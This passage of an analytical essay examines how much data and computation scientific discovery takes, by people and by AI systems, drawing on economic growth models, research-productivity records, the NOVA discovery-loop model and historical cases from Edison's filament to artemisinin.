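In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a limit to how far a larger model can make up for less data. He uses the Chinchilla scaling laws, which express a language model's error in predicting text as the sum of a fixed minimum, a size term that shrinks as the model grows, and a data term that shrinks as the training data grow. When a model makes the best use of its training compute, the size and data terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could nearly double without raising the total error. The data term is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (amount of data)^0.28, so the infinitely large model could reach the same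 error with about a tenth of the data.

Patel estimates that people need thousands to millions of times less data than current models, and concludes that making these models larger can't close the gap. But the calculation applies only to the training method behind the equations, so it doesn't rule out larger savings from repeated passes over the data or from a different learning algorithm. It also concerns errors in predicting text, and a small improvement in prediction may bring a large improvement in some skill.

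### Have AI systems become better learners?

Patel argues more broadly that AI systems have improved mainly because labs gave them more and better data, and that it isn't clear they have become much better at learning from each example. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, between 50,000 and about a million times as many. Even after this training, labs pay hundreds of specialists to demonstrate a single further skill, such as turning old documents into polished Word files, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language.

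Patel also notes that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can collect data from a model's public interface but can't copy its training tricks that way, so he infers that the progress must come from data. This is weaker evidence, because rivals can also read published research or hire each other's staff.

His argument is about data, but it also applies to computation. Labs produce much of the new data by reinforcement learning. A model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, a verifier picks out the good ones, and the lab trains the model to produce more like them. This is a search, so the computation it takes depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. If the model almost never succeeds, it has almost nothing to learn from, and Patel thinks this is why labs also need so many human demonstrations. A model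 that learned more from each success would need less of this search.

The token count excludes what people learn by seeing, touching and moving. Patel estimates that including the senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap considerably. But he argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence with much less sensory data. Some of the model's extra data also goes into learning a wider range of subjects, since a frontier model learns parts of medicine, law and dozens of languages, and no single person learns all of that.

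Another reply is that efficiency should be judged by how well a model learns once it has been trained. A finished model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Chopra suggests that training prepares a model for this much as evolution prepared babies to learn language. If so, successive models may have become more efficient learners once trained, even if training itself remains wasteful. Patel's evidence can't settle this because he doesn't compare how much data successive models need to reach the same level of skill. Chollet's rules for a fair comparison require a fixed level of skill, a shared range of tasks and similar priors.

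One can also accept Patel's argument but doubt that it matters much. He says himself that labs can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still profit, because they spread the cost of training over billions of sessions.

### Who paid for the prior

Chopra's strongest answer to the more-with-less view is that efficient searchers, such as experts and babies, rely on priors that took years of study or evolution to build. He describes reinforcement learning similarly, as a way to do the search in advance. The lab searches heavily during training so that the finished model can find similar answers with less computation.

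Patel and Chollet both argue that evolution's contribution is small. Patel notes that the human genome holds at most about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, so the genome can't contain anything like a trained model. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for a learning process that each person then has to go through. Chollet calls evolution an extremely low-bandwidth way to transfer information, one that can record only what stays stable over long periods.

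These arguments limit the size of the inherited prior, but they don't show that it took little computation to find. The answer to the 60-choice problem is only 60 bits long, but finding it takes an enormous blind search. A few good settings for a brain could likewise be short to write down but extremely hard to discover. Chollet's formula has the same gap, because it counts how much relevant information a prior contains but leaves out the computation that produced it. Yudkowsky's option of dividing by earlier optimisation comes closer to Chopra's objection.

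The reply is that a prior has to be built only once and can be used many times. Suppose that building the 90% guide takes as much computation as 10¹⁵ attempts. If it works on only one 60-choice problem, that discovery takes about 10¹⁵ attempts in total, which is a lot but still a thousand times fewer than a blind search. If it works on a trillion such problems, each takes about 1,560 attempts, of which 1,000 are its share of building the guide. For problems with only 20 choices, where a blind search takes about a million attempts, the guide has to work on about a billion of them before it saves more computation than it took to build. So the harder the problems, the fewer a prior has to be used on before it saves computation overall, provided that it fits them.

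An equal share of the training compute may not count toward a discovery at all, depending on what is being measured. A company that trains a model to sell programming help would have trained it whether or not a mathematician later used it on a conjecture, so the discovery adds only the inference compute, including failed attempts. An estimate of the compute needed to make the discovery from scratch has to include the training too. Both figures are legitimate, and each side of the debate can quote the one that supports its position.

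The main disagreement is about how long a prior stays useful for solving open problems. Routine tasks resemble one another, so a prior that helps with one usually helps with the next. But an open problem may be open precisely because existing knowledge provides little information about its solution. The rejoinder succeeds if one trained model can make thousands of discoveries, because the training computation is then spread over all of them, but not if every important discovery requires a new round of training.

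Measuring this would require a list of problems that nobody had solved when a model's training ended, along with a verifier for each. Researchers would run the finished model on the whole list without further training, record all the inference compute, and count the solutions. The computation per discovery is then

(training compute ÷ number of discoveries) + (total inference compute ÷ number of discoveries)

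and they could repeat the measurement with later models, on problems of similar difficulty whose solutions those models had never seen. They could also train a second model with the same computation but without the literature related to the problems, to find out how much search that part of the prior saves.

If the more-with-less view is right, the sum should fall from one generation to the next as people find better ways to learn and search. On Chopra's view, each model should solve only a few problems that the previous one couldn't, so the training share should stay large. A fall in inference compute alone wouldn't show which view is right, because labs may have moved the search into training.

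## Whether each new discovery costs more than the last

The average computation per result can hide a rising trend. If a field's first hundred results took an hour of computation each and its next hundred took a month each, the average would be about two weeks, half of what the latest results took. If computation per result kept rising like this, it would support the steep cost reading. Economists have modelled the question since the 1990s, and their records for computer chips, crops and medicines go back decades.

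### Keeping the best idea so far

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), the economist Samuel Kortum models research as a series of random draws from all the techniques that might exist. Researchers in the model keep the best technique they have drawn so far, so a new draw counts as progress only if it is better.

In the simplest version, the draws are independent and the distribution never changes. Each of the first *n* draws is then equally likely to be the best, so the *n*th draw sets a new record with probability 1/*n*. Ten draws produce 2.9 records on average, 100 produce 5.2 and 1,000 produce 7.5. After 1,000 draws, researchers have an even chance of beating the record within the next 1,000, and after a million, the same chance within the next million. Each new record therefore tends to take more draws than the last, whatever the distribution. Kortum used this to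 explain why the number of patents in the United States stayed fairly steady for decades while the number of researchers grew.

How much each record improves on the last depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how quickly ideas get rarer as they get better.

| How the quality of ideas varies | Average best of 1,000 draws | Average best of 1,000,000 draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
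| Bell curve (in standard deviations above the mean) | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Exponential tail (mean 1) | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Power-law tail (*b* = 2, minimum 1) | 56 | 1,770 |

With an exponential tail, each extra unit of quality makes an idea 2.7 times rarer, so improving the best result by one unit takes 2.7 times as many draws. With a power-law tail of index *b*, the chance that an idea exceeds quality *x* is proportional to 1/*x*ᵇ, and the best of *n* draws grows as *n* to the power 1/*b*. At *b* = 2, an idea that is twice as good is four times as rare, so doubling the best result takes four times as many draws.

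Kortum needed the power law to explain steady economic growth. At *b* = 2, a 10% improvement requires 21% more total draws, however advanced technology already is. Technology can then improve by a constant percentage every year only if the number of researchers also grows by a constant percentage. With a fixed number of researchers, technology's growth rate falls towards zero.

### Combining old ideas

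Martin Weitzman argues in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) that the stock of possible ideas grows too, because people make new ideas by combining old ones. Edison did this when he tried one material after another as a lamp filament. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and 100 ideas make 4,950. If one pair in ten gives a useful new idea, the 100 ideas become 595, which make 176,715 pairs. Another round gives about 17,800 ideas and 158 million pairs.

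Soon nobody can test all the pairs. Weitzman concludes that growth is limited less by the supply of possible ideas than by people's capacity to turn them into something usable. In this example, a discovery takes ten tests on average, however many ideas already exist. This is close to having unlimited $10 problems, where whoever can run more tests makes more discoveries. But this holds only if the success rate stays at one in ten. If researchers try the most promising pairs first, the rate falls and later discoveries take more tests.

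Charles Jones combined the two models in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023). If every possible selection of *n* ingredients counts as a recipe, there are 2ⁿ recipes. With an exponential tail, the best of them improves by the same amount, about 0.7 units, with each added ingredient. Progress can therefore keep pace with the number of ingredients even if no idea is extraordinarily good. But each new ingredient also doubles the number of recipes to test, as each new choice does in the 60-choice problem.

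### When longer thinking pays off

The same mathematics applies when a person or a model generates many plans and chooses the best. If the distribution of plan quality has an exponential or thinner tail, the quality of the best plan grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plans. Going from 1,000 plans to a million then brings no more improvement than going from one to 1,000. If plan quality follows a bell curve, the returns diminish slightly faster.

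Looking further ahead also often has logarithmic returns, because the number of plans to compare multiplies with every step. Discarding weak options early lets a planner look further with the same computation, but returns remain logarithmic if every step adds the same amount to the plan's value.

Thinking longer can nevertheless give better than logarithmic returns. If each step doubles the value of a plan and the planner has to compare only two options at each step, the value grows in direct proportion to the computation. A power-law tail in the distribution of plan values also gives better returns, if the planner can recognise an exceptional plan without carrying it out. Improving one plan step by step can also do better than drawing new ones from scratch, as intermediate tests did in the 60-choice problem.

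Some questions instead need more data, which computation can't supply. If an error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy requires measurements about 32 times more precise.

### A model of AI discovery

Labs often retrain AI systems on their own successes, so the probability of each candidate changes as the search goes on. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model this as a loop with four steps:

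1. **Generate:** an AI model produces a batch of candidates.
2. **Verify:** a verifier accepts or rejects each candidate.
3. **Accumulate:** the system adds the accepted candidates to an archive.
4. **Retrain:** the lab updates the model using the archive, which changes the candidates it produces next.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It generates formal proofs, which a computer then checks.

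Each new discovery takes more computation than the last because the model repeats itself. Suppose the probability that a model produces its *j*th most likely correct result is proportional to 1/*j*^α. If α is 2, the 10th result appears a hundredth as often as the first. After *S* correct candidates, including repeats, the model has probably produced most of the results with a probability above 1/*S* and few of those far below it. That boundary lies at a rank proportional to *S*^(1/α), so finding *D* different results takes a number of candidates proportional to *D*^α.

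At α = 2, doubling the number of discoveries quadruples the total computation required. At α = 1.5 it multiplies the total by 2.8, and at α = 1.05 by about 2.1. The average computation per discovery grows as *D*^(α − 1), where *D* is the number of discoveries, so at α = 2 it doubles whenever *D* doubles. If the available computation doubles every year, the number of discoveries doubles every α years.

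This rise is much slower than the exponential growth in the 60-choice problem. At α = 2, a thousand times more computation still gives 32 times as many discoveries. But NOVA counts a minor lemma and a major theorem as one discovery each. It also counts only the resources used to generate candidates, leaving out retraining and verification. If verification takes far more resources than generation, the number of tests a lab can run limits its discoveries, as in Weitzman's model.

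The exponent determines how fast the required computation rises, but not how much is needed at the start. Avestimehr and colleagues illustrate their law with α = 2 for elementary mathematics and α = 1.05 for open problems, but they call these values placeholders and didn't estimate them from data. Even if 1.05 were right, open problems could take a great deal of computation from the start, because each attempt might be long and few might succeed. The law also assumes that the share of candidates that are correct, including repeats, stays above some minimum. If it doesn't, the required computation can rise faster.

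### The contamination trap

As discoveries get rarer, a verifier's mistakes make up a larger share of the results it accepts. Suppose nine in ten of a model's candidates are wrong and the verifier accepts one in 1,000 of the wrong ones. It then accepts nine wrong candidates in every 10,000 it checks. If it also accepts 100 correct new results, about 8% of the additions to the archive are wrong. Once the easy results are in the archive and only one candidate in 10,000 is both correct and new, 90% of the additions are wrong.

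Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. The verifier is as accurate as before, but it would now have to be 100 times more accurate to keep the share of wrong additions at 8%. Retraining can make this worse, because a model trained on a wrong result may produce it again, along with similar ones. A formal proof checker avoids the trap because it doesn't accept invalid proofs. Simulations and laboratory tests can give false positives, and reducing these usually takes more computation or more experiments per candidate. So even where the work of generating candidates grows slowly, the work of checking them may grow quickly.

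### Do discoveries make later ones easier?

Avestimehr and colleagues show that retraining a model on its past discoveries can make some new ones impossible, though it might be expected to keep the computation needed for each discovery from rising. If retraining keeps favouring results already in the archive, other results become less likely each time. Suppose an undiscovered theorem has a 10% chance of appearing in the next batch, and that chance halves after every round. The chances over all future rounds add up to only 20%, so the model will probably never find the theorem.

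Their remedy is to anchor the model to a fixed *base distribution*, for example by mixing the original training data into each round. The probability of any result then stays within a constant factor of its original value, so the model can still find rare results. If the other conditions hold and the set of results is finite, the model eventually finds every result that has some chance under the base distribution. But the constant factor also limits how much the model can learn. However many discoveries it makes, the remaining ones never become more than a fixed number of times as likely as they were at the start, so α stays the same.

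This assumption matters more than any other in NOVA to how much computation discovery takes, and it fits the history of science poorly. Calculus made routine many problems that had required individual ingenuity, and X-ray crystallography let chemists determine structures they once had to infer from reactions. At α = 2, learning would keep the computation per discovery constant if each doubling of the number of discoveries made the remaining ones twice as likely. If learning improved the odds more than that, the computation per discovery would fall for a while, though never below the amount needed for one candidate.

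In NOVA, a human expert can change the odds. An expert who makes new correct results ten times as common among the candidates, and doubles the share of those results that the verifier accepts, makes the system 20 times as productive. The expert may also suggest approaches that the model had almost no chance of trying. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that NOVA doesn't capture conceptual reframing or new kinds of measurement. The cost law is therefore more convincing for repeated use of one trained model than for a whole field over many years, in which people replace both the models and the methods.

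### Chips, crops and cancer

The best-known evidence on whole fields comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It measures research productivity by dividing a growth rate, such as the yearly percentage increase in crop yields, by the number of researchers working towards that growth. Because many firms report only their research spending, the paper estimates an effective number of researchers by dividing that spending by the wage of skilled workers.

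For computer chips, the growth rate comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This doubling continued for decades, but Bloom and colleagues find that sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every decade.

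Seed research shows a similar decline in productivity, of about 5% a year. Between 1969 and 2009, corn and soybean yields grew at a fairly steady rate, while seed research, on the narrowest definition, grew more than twentyfold. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity is about 41 times lower.

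Research productivity has fallen less steadily in medicine. Bloom and colleagues compare the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of publications reporting clinical trials. For cancer, the ratio rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each publication, then fell to just over one by 2006. So research productivity can rise for a decade, which is hard to explain if researchers only use up a fixed stock of ideas.

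Research productivity might fall for each product but stay constant overall if researchers keep moving to new products as old ones become harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues therefore also examined US companies, which can change products, and found that their research productivity fell on average too. This weakens the objection, although new companies and new industries may still provide easier problems.

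### What counts as one unit of progress

The decline depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about two-millionfold in 42 years. If the number of researchers grows 18-fold over that time, each researcher adds more than 100,000 times as many transistors as before. By that measure, ideas about chips have become much easier to find.

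Bloom and colleagues set out to test whether a constant number of researchers can produce constant percentage growth, as some theories of economic growth assume. Percentages are the right measure for that question, and the records are strong evidence against the assumption. They are weaker evidence about how much research a single discovery takes, because they measure percentage gains and transistors rather than discoveries. A 1% increase in corn yields could come from one important idea or from 50 small ones.

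The count of researchers is uncertain too, because chip companies also pay for research on energy use, software and the design of particular products. The estimated decline is much steeper with some choices of companies, especially those that give Intel a large weight, so some of it may reflect that one company's rising expenses. Across the whole economy, productivity growth also depends on regulation, education and how quickly businesses adopt existing ideas.

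All these records measure people and money, not computation. A chip designer today uses vastly more computation than one in 1971, so the computation used for each doubling must have grown much more than 18-fold. But that doesn't show how much of it the designers needed, since they would also have used more just because it became cheaper. Spending on computation may have risen far less than the number of FLOPs used. The records support the view that progress within an established field takes more and more effort, but we can't derive an exponent for the computation from them.

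### The burden of knowledge and other explanations

In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky argues that innovation naturally gets harder because researchers, like miners, take what is most accessible first. He thinks an innovator mostly finds an idea sooner than somebody else would have. In his view, reforming universities or reviving the culture of a past golden age would help less than increasing the number of people able to do research. Without population growth or something like advanced AI, he expects innovation to stagnate eventually.

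Mining is a useful comparison partly because it shows how the argument can fail. Better machinery has often let miners work poorer ore without raising the price of the metal. Likewise, whether new ideas take more resources to find depends on whether researchers' tools have improved enough to make up for the easier discoveries already made.

Another explanation is the *burden of knowledge*. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything. Studies of scientists and inventors have found that they tend to make their first major contributions later in life, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, as the explanation predicts. Harrison's *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (2024) found that the numbers of authors and references per AI paper also rose between 1983 and 2023. A commenter replied that researchers may simply face more pressure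 to publish and collaborate. Harrison accepted that the evidence was weaker than he had first suggested, but noted that academic customs can't explain the larger teams on patents.

The main objection is that researchers don't have to learn everything their predecessors knew. A student who learns that planets move in ellipses can skip the elaborate systems of circles that earlier astronomers used to predict the same motions. A biologist can buy a DNA sequencer without knowing how to build one. New theories and tools can therefore reduce the burden of knowledge as well as add to it. The ages and team sizes might instead reflect institutions that have become worse at supporting research, for example by favouring established scientists or projects with predictable results.

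Declining institutions probably explain part of the trend in universities, but they explain the whole pattern less convincingly. Chip makers, seed companies and hospitals have different funding and incentives, yet research productivity has fallen in all three. A common cause, such as easier ideas running out, explains this more simply. Still, the records alone aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributes.

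The cause of the decline matters for predicting the cost of discovery by AI. Every new physicist has to spend years learning physics, whereas a lab can train a model once and then run thousands of copies. If the burden of knowledge caused most of the decline, predictions based on human records would overstate how quickly the cost of AI discovery will rise. Harrison similarly argues that a general AI able to read every relevant publication would escape this constraint. But if the easy ideas are running out, AI systems will have the same difficulty, though better priors may help them find some of the harder ideas. AI research may also have diminishing returns, which would make the next improvement in those priors more expensive.

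### Faster screening, fewer drugs

Drug research is the clearest case of discoveries becoming more expensive even as testing candidates became much cheaper. Jack Scannell and colleagues report in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold in total. They named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

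Over part of the same period, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and testing a collection of molecules against a protein became about ten times cheaper. If finding drugs depended mainly on the number of candidates tested, the cost per drug should have fallen.

Scannell and colleagues offer several explanations, some of which have little to do with how hard it is to discover a working molecule. A new drug has to improve on the effective drugs already available, many of them now cheap. They call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since a new band would struggle if people could get all the Beatles' records free and never tired of them. Regulators have also demanded more evidence of safety after past disasters, and companies spent heavily when profits were high. Scannell and colleagues also suggest that the industry put too much faith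 in screening large numbers of molecules against a single target in the laboratory.

Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020) that the number of new drugs per billion dollars stopped falling around 2010 and then started to rise. They attributed this partly to better information, such as genetic evidence that a target affects the disease, and partly to more work on rare diseases and more accommodating regulators. Sixty years of rising costs are therefore not enough to establish a law.

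In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley explain mathematically how cheap screening could have helped so little. They define a test's *predictive validity* as the correlation between its results and what happens in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and 0 means it ranks them no better than chance. They calculate that when successful drugs are rare, raising the correlation by just 0.1 can help more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

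A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a bell curve and researchers choose the candidate with the highest test score. If quality and scores are both measured in standard deviations from the mean, the average true quality of their choice is the average top score multiplied by the correlation between test scores and true quality. With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, it is 3.24 × 0.5, or 1.62. Testing 10,000 candidates raises it to 1.93. Raising the correlation to 0.6 with 1,000 candidates gives 1.94, slightly more than testing ten times as many.

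As with Kortum's draws, screening more candidates helps less and less, whereas the benefit of a better test is proportional to the improvement. A test with a correlation of 0.5 would need about 10 billion candidates to match what a perfect test achieves with 1,000. The calculation leaves out the cost of developing a better test, which may be far higher than that of screening more molecules.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that this may also explain why drugs became more expensive to find. When researchers had a test that predicted patients' responses well, they used it to find good drugs, which reduced the demand for more drugs of that kind. The remaining diseases disproportionately lacked a good test. On this account, the industry ran out of uses for its best tests as it made the easiest discoveries, and cheaper screening could make up for only a small part of that loss.

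## How much searching past breakthroughs took

Notebooks, patents and memoirs often record how many materials, molecules or theories a discoverer tried. They contain much less about rivals who failed, and nothing about computation, most of which happened in people's heads. The number of candidates tried is therefore the best starting point for comparing past breakthroughs.

### Edison's filament

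Thomas Edison's search for a filament, the thin strip that glows inside a light bulb, is the usual example of discovery by trial and error. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, Edison tried thousands of materials before he found one that worked. Edison later claimed to have tested at least 6,000 plant materials.

Edison's team tested most of those plants after its first success. In October 1879, the team made a lamp with a carbonised cotton thread that burned for more than half a day. They then searched for something more durable and settled on bamboo, which lasted over 1,000 hours. The thousands of tests are therefore mainly evidence of what it took to find a good commercial filament, and the team needed far fewer to show that a carbon filament could work at all.

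A calculation had also narrowed the search. Edison wanted to light whole districts from one power station, and the copper cables would have been far too expensive if each lamp drew a large current. A lamp with 100 times the resistance gives the same power with a tenth of the current, so it needs only a hundredth of the copper for the same loss in the cables. This ruled out the thick carbon rods that many earlier inventors had used. Edison could also use a mercury pump, invented in 1865, that removed enough air to keep the carbon from burning up. The historians Robert Friedel and Paul Israel list more than 20 earlier inventors of incandescent lamps, and Joseph Swan demonstrated a carbon lamp in England at about the same time as Edison.

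### The ammonia catalyst

The search for an ammonia catalyst at the German chemical company BASF was just as wide and is better documented. In 1908, the chemist Fritz Haber offered BASF a method of making ammonia, the basis of most fertiliser, from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. The method needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Haber's best catalysts were osmium, of which the world had at most a few dozen kilograms, and uranium, which oxygen and water quickly ruined. Carl Bosch led the effort to turn the method into an industrial process, and Alwin Mittasch ran the search for a better catalyst.

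Mittasch is commonly said to have tried about 2,500 substances in about 6,500 tests. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) gives 20,000 tests over the years, on 24 small reactors that ran day and night. In *Making Ammonia*, Johnson (2022) gives more than 20,000 materials in only a few years, but also reports that the laboratory tested 50 to 100 materials a week. At that rate, 20,000 materials would take four to eight years. Bosch's figure of 20,000 tests seems more likely than 20,000 materials, since one material could go through many tests. The common figure of 6,500 tests may cover a shorter period than Bosch's.

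As with Edison, much of the work came after the main discovery. Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol delivered a working laboratory apparatus in July 1909. Bosch quotes a BASF patent from April 1910 that already describes how adding small amounts of other substances makes a metal a more active catalyst. Even at 100 tests a week from the day the apparatus arrived, Mittasch's team could have run only about 4,200 tests by the date of that patent. The other 16,000 or so must have gone into finding better mixtures and checking how long they lasted. The result was iron with small additions of this kind, and Ertl (2018) notes that almost all ammonia plants still use this type of catalyst.

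Mittasch started with a great deal of existing knowledge. Haber had shown that a catalyst could work and had measured how much ammonia the reaction could yield. BASF knew from making sulphuric acid that additives could improve a catalyst and impurities could poison it. Bosch recalls that his team had from the outset a broadly correct idea of how mixed catalysts worked.

Haber and Mittasch had both attached great importance to pure substances, an inherited assumption that made the search harder. Wilhelm Ostwald had tried iron years earlier and thought he had made ammonia, until the young Bosch showed that the nitrogen came from the iron itself. In 1910, Haber wrote to BASF that iron, which they had tried hundreds of times in pure form, now worked when impure. Hundreds more tests of pure iron would not have found this catalyst.

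BASF also had to build a reactor that could withstand hot hydrogen under pressure. Bosch's first steel tubes burst after 80 hours. He examined them under a microscope and found that hydrogen had entered the steel and destroyed its structure. His team tried one protective metal after another, but hydrogen either destroyed them or passed through them. Bosch then stopped trying to keep the hydrogen out and used a thin lining of soft steel to hold the gas and a strong outer jacket to bear the pressure, with holes in the jacket to let escaping hydrogen out harmlessly. The first test reactor built this way worked. Finding the catalyst had taken thousands of trials, but Bosch avoided most of a second search for the reactor by changing the problem he was trying to solve. To do that, he had to know why the tubes had failed, and his training as a metallurgist allowed him to find out.

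### The Wright brothers and Langley

The first powered flight is a well-known case of a small budget beating a large one. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department and about $20,000 from other funds to build an aeroplane that could carry a pilot. It crashed into the Potomac River on both attempts in late 1903. Nine days after the second crash, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in North Carolina. By their own account, they had spent less than $1,000.

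After their first two gliders produced too little lift, the Wrights suspected that the published figures they had relied on were wrong. In late 1901 they built a wooden wind tunnel about six feet long. Over about two months, they tried up to 200 miniature wings in it and measured a few dozen carefully. They then made hundreds of flights in a new glider to learn how to control it before adding an engine. Because they tested lift, control and power separately, a mistake in one didn't hide progress in the others, much as a test after each choice helps in the 60-choice problem.

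Langley also ran intermediate tests. His unpiloted steam-powered models flew more than half a mile in 1896, and his full-sized aeroplane had a much more powerful engine than the Wrights'. He had a larger budget than they did, but none of his tests showed whether a pilot could control the machine in the air, which was one of the hardest parts of the problem.

The $1,000 doesn't include the brothers' time or the work they built on. Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides before he died in a crash in 1896, and Octave Chanute had published a survey of earlier flying machines and designed a braced biplane glider that the Wrights adapted. Wilbur began his reading with a list of publications he requested from Langley's institution. Other builders of powered aeroplanes, including Hiram Maxim in Britain and Clément Ader in France, had spent large sums without achieving controlled flight. Adding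 Langley's spending alone raises the total from $1,000 to about $71,000.

### The double helix and general relativity

James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953 after building only a few models. So few were enough because, by a simplified count, four choices with two options each allowed only 16 types of model. The molecule might have two chains or three, its backbone might be on the inside or the outside, neighbouring chains might run in the same or opposite directions, and its bases, the units that carry the genetic code, might pair with the same base or a different one.

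Other people's results settled nearly all the open questions about DNA's structure. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work showed that the backbone was on the outside, and Crick inferred from the symmetry of her crystals that two chains ran in opposite directions. Erwin Chargaff had found that DNA contains equal amounts of certain pairs of bases. Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told Watson that the textbooks drew the bases in the wrong form, and with the right form the pairs fitted together. Watson and Crick had wrongly proposed three chains in 1951, before they had most of this information, and Linus Pauling, a leading chemist, published another incorrect three-chain structure in early 1953. The final search was small because several laboratories had spent years producing the results that narrowed it.

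Albert Einstein's search for general relativity was also narrow, but it took eight years. In 1907 he realised that a person falling freely doesn't feel their own weight, which suggested to him that gravity and acceleration are closely related. He wanted equations that held in any system of coordinates, conserved energy and momentum, and agreed with Newton's theory when gravity was weak. His friend Marcel Grossmann showed him that mathematicians had already developed the geometry he needed. Historians who studied his notebook from 1912 and 1913 found only a handful of serious candidate equations.

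Einstein came close to the right equations in that notebook but rejected them, partly because he wrongly thought they disagreed with Newton's theory. He and Grossmann published a different set in 1913. Mercury's orbit drifts about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, calculated that the 1913 equations explained only 18 of them. He returned to the earlier approach in 1915, and the new equations explained all 43. So most of the delay came from a mistaken test rather than a lack of candidate equations. Max Abraham, Gunnar Nordström and Gustav Mie had proposed rival theories of gravity. The mathematician David Hilbert reached essentially the same equations as Einstein at about the same time.

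This case counts somewhat against Chopra's suggestion that an AI system could discover general relativity by generating large numbers of candidate theories, since it shows at least that someone with Einstein's prior didn't need large numbers. But a notebook contains only the ideas that seemed worth writing down. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that useless combinations of ideas never reach an inventor's conscious mind. He compared the inventor to an examiner who questions only students who have passed an earlier exam. If he was right, Einstein may have unconsciously rejected a great many ideas.

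### Artemisinin

The search for the malaria drug artemisinin is the closest this history comes to a controlled comparison, because two governments looked for new malaria drugs at about the same time in different ways. During the Vietnam War, malaria parasites were becoming resistant to existing drugs. Asimov Press' *Discovering an Antimalarial Drug in Mao’s China* reports that the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research in the United States screened more than 250,000 compounds over 12 years. China began a secret programme, Project 523, in 1967. Two years later, its leaders recruited Tu Youyou because, according to Chemistry World, she knew both modern laboratory methods and traditional Chinese medicine.

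Tu (2011) writes in *The discovery of artemisinin (qinghaosu) and gifts from Chinese medicine* that her group looked into more than 2,000 herbal preparations and picked out 640 that might work against malaria. They tested more than 380 extracts from about 200 herbs on infected mice. The American programme had about 650 times as many compounds as Tu's group had extracts.

The American search also led to a drug, mefloquine, in the 1970s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artemisinin’s Rocky Road to Globalization*, although people often say that mass screening failed and old books succeeded. The counts aren't directly comparable either, because a plant extract contains many compounds. If each of Tu's 380 extracts had held 500 compounds, together they would have contained up to 190,000 different ones, though many plants share the same compounds. One experiment could therefore rule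 out hundreds of compounds, as long as any useful one was present in a large enough dose.

Accounts also differ on how prominent sweet wormwood (*Artemisia annua*) was in the old texts. China Daily's *They change the world with a noteless herb* (2024) credits Yu Yagang, another member of Project 523, with compiling herbs from old sources and putting sweet wormwood on the list for testing. A pepper extract had already disappointed the team. According to China Daily, sweet wormwood was the herb that appeared most often, but Tu recalls finding only one relevant reference to its use against malaria symptoms.

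The team had already tested the plant, and on this account the reference mainly helped by correcting a test that was wrongly ruling it out. An early extract had worked fairly well in mice, but they couldn't repeat the result. Tu then read in a fourth-century handbook by Ge Hong that patients should soak the herb in water, wring it out and drink the juice. The recipe didn't involve heating, so she wondered if the heat in her usual extraction method was destroying the active ingredient. She switched to a lower temperature, and on 4 October 1971 her group obtained an extract that cleared the parasites from all the infected mice.

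The team almost made a similar mistake with patients. The first artemisinin tablets gave poor results because they didn't break up properly. Capsules of the same substance worked. Searching through more candidates wouldn't have helped in either case, because the team already had the right one and was testing it badly.

Tu's 380 extracts were only a small part of the effort. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Project 523 involved more than 60 organisations and about 500 scientists. If all 500 had worked full time from the start of the project until Tu's successful extract, they would have done about 2,200 years of work. That overstates the work that went into finding artemisinin, since many of them worked on other things and some developed other useful drugs. But counting only the 380 extracts leaves out far too much, including whatever trial and error lay behind Ge Hong's recipe.

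### Proofs that needed a computer

Two mathematical results come closer to the kind of discovery Chopra means, because a computer did work that nobody could have done by hand. The four-colour theorem, which Francis Guthrie proposed in 1852, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that mathematicians accepted for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

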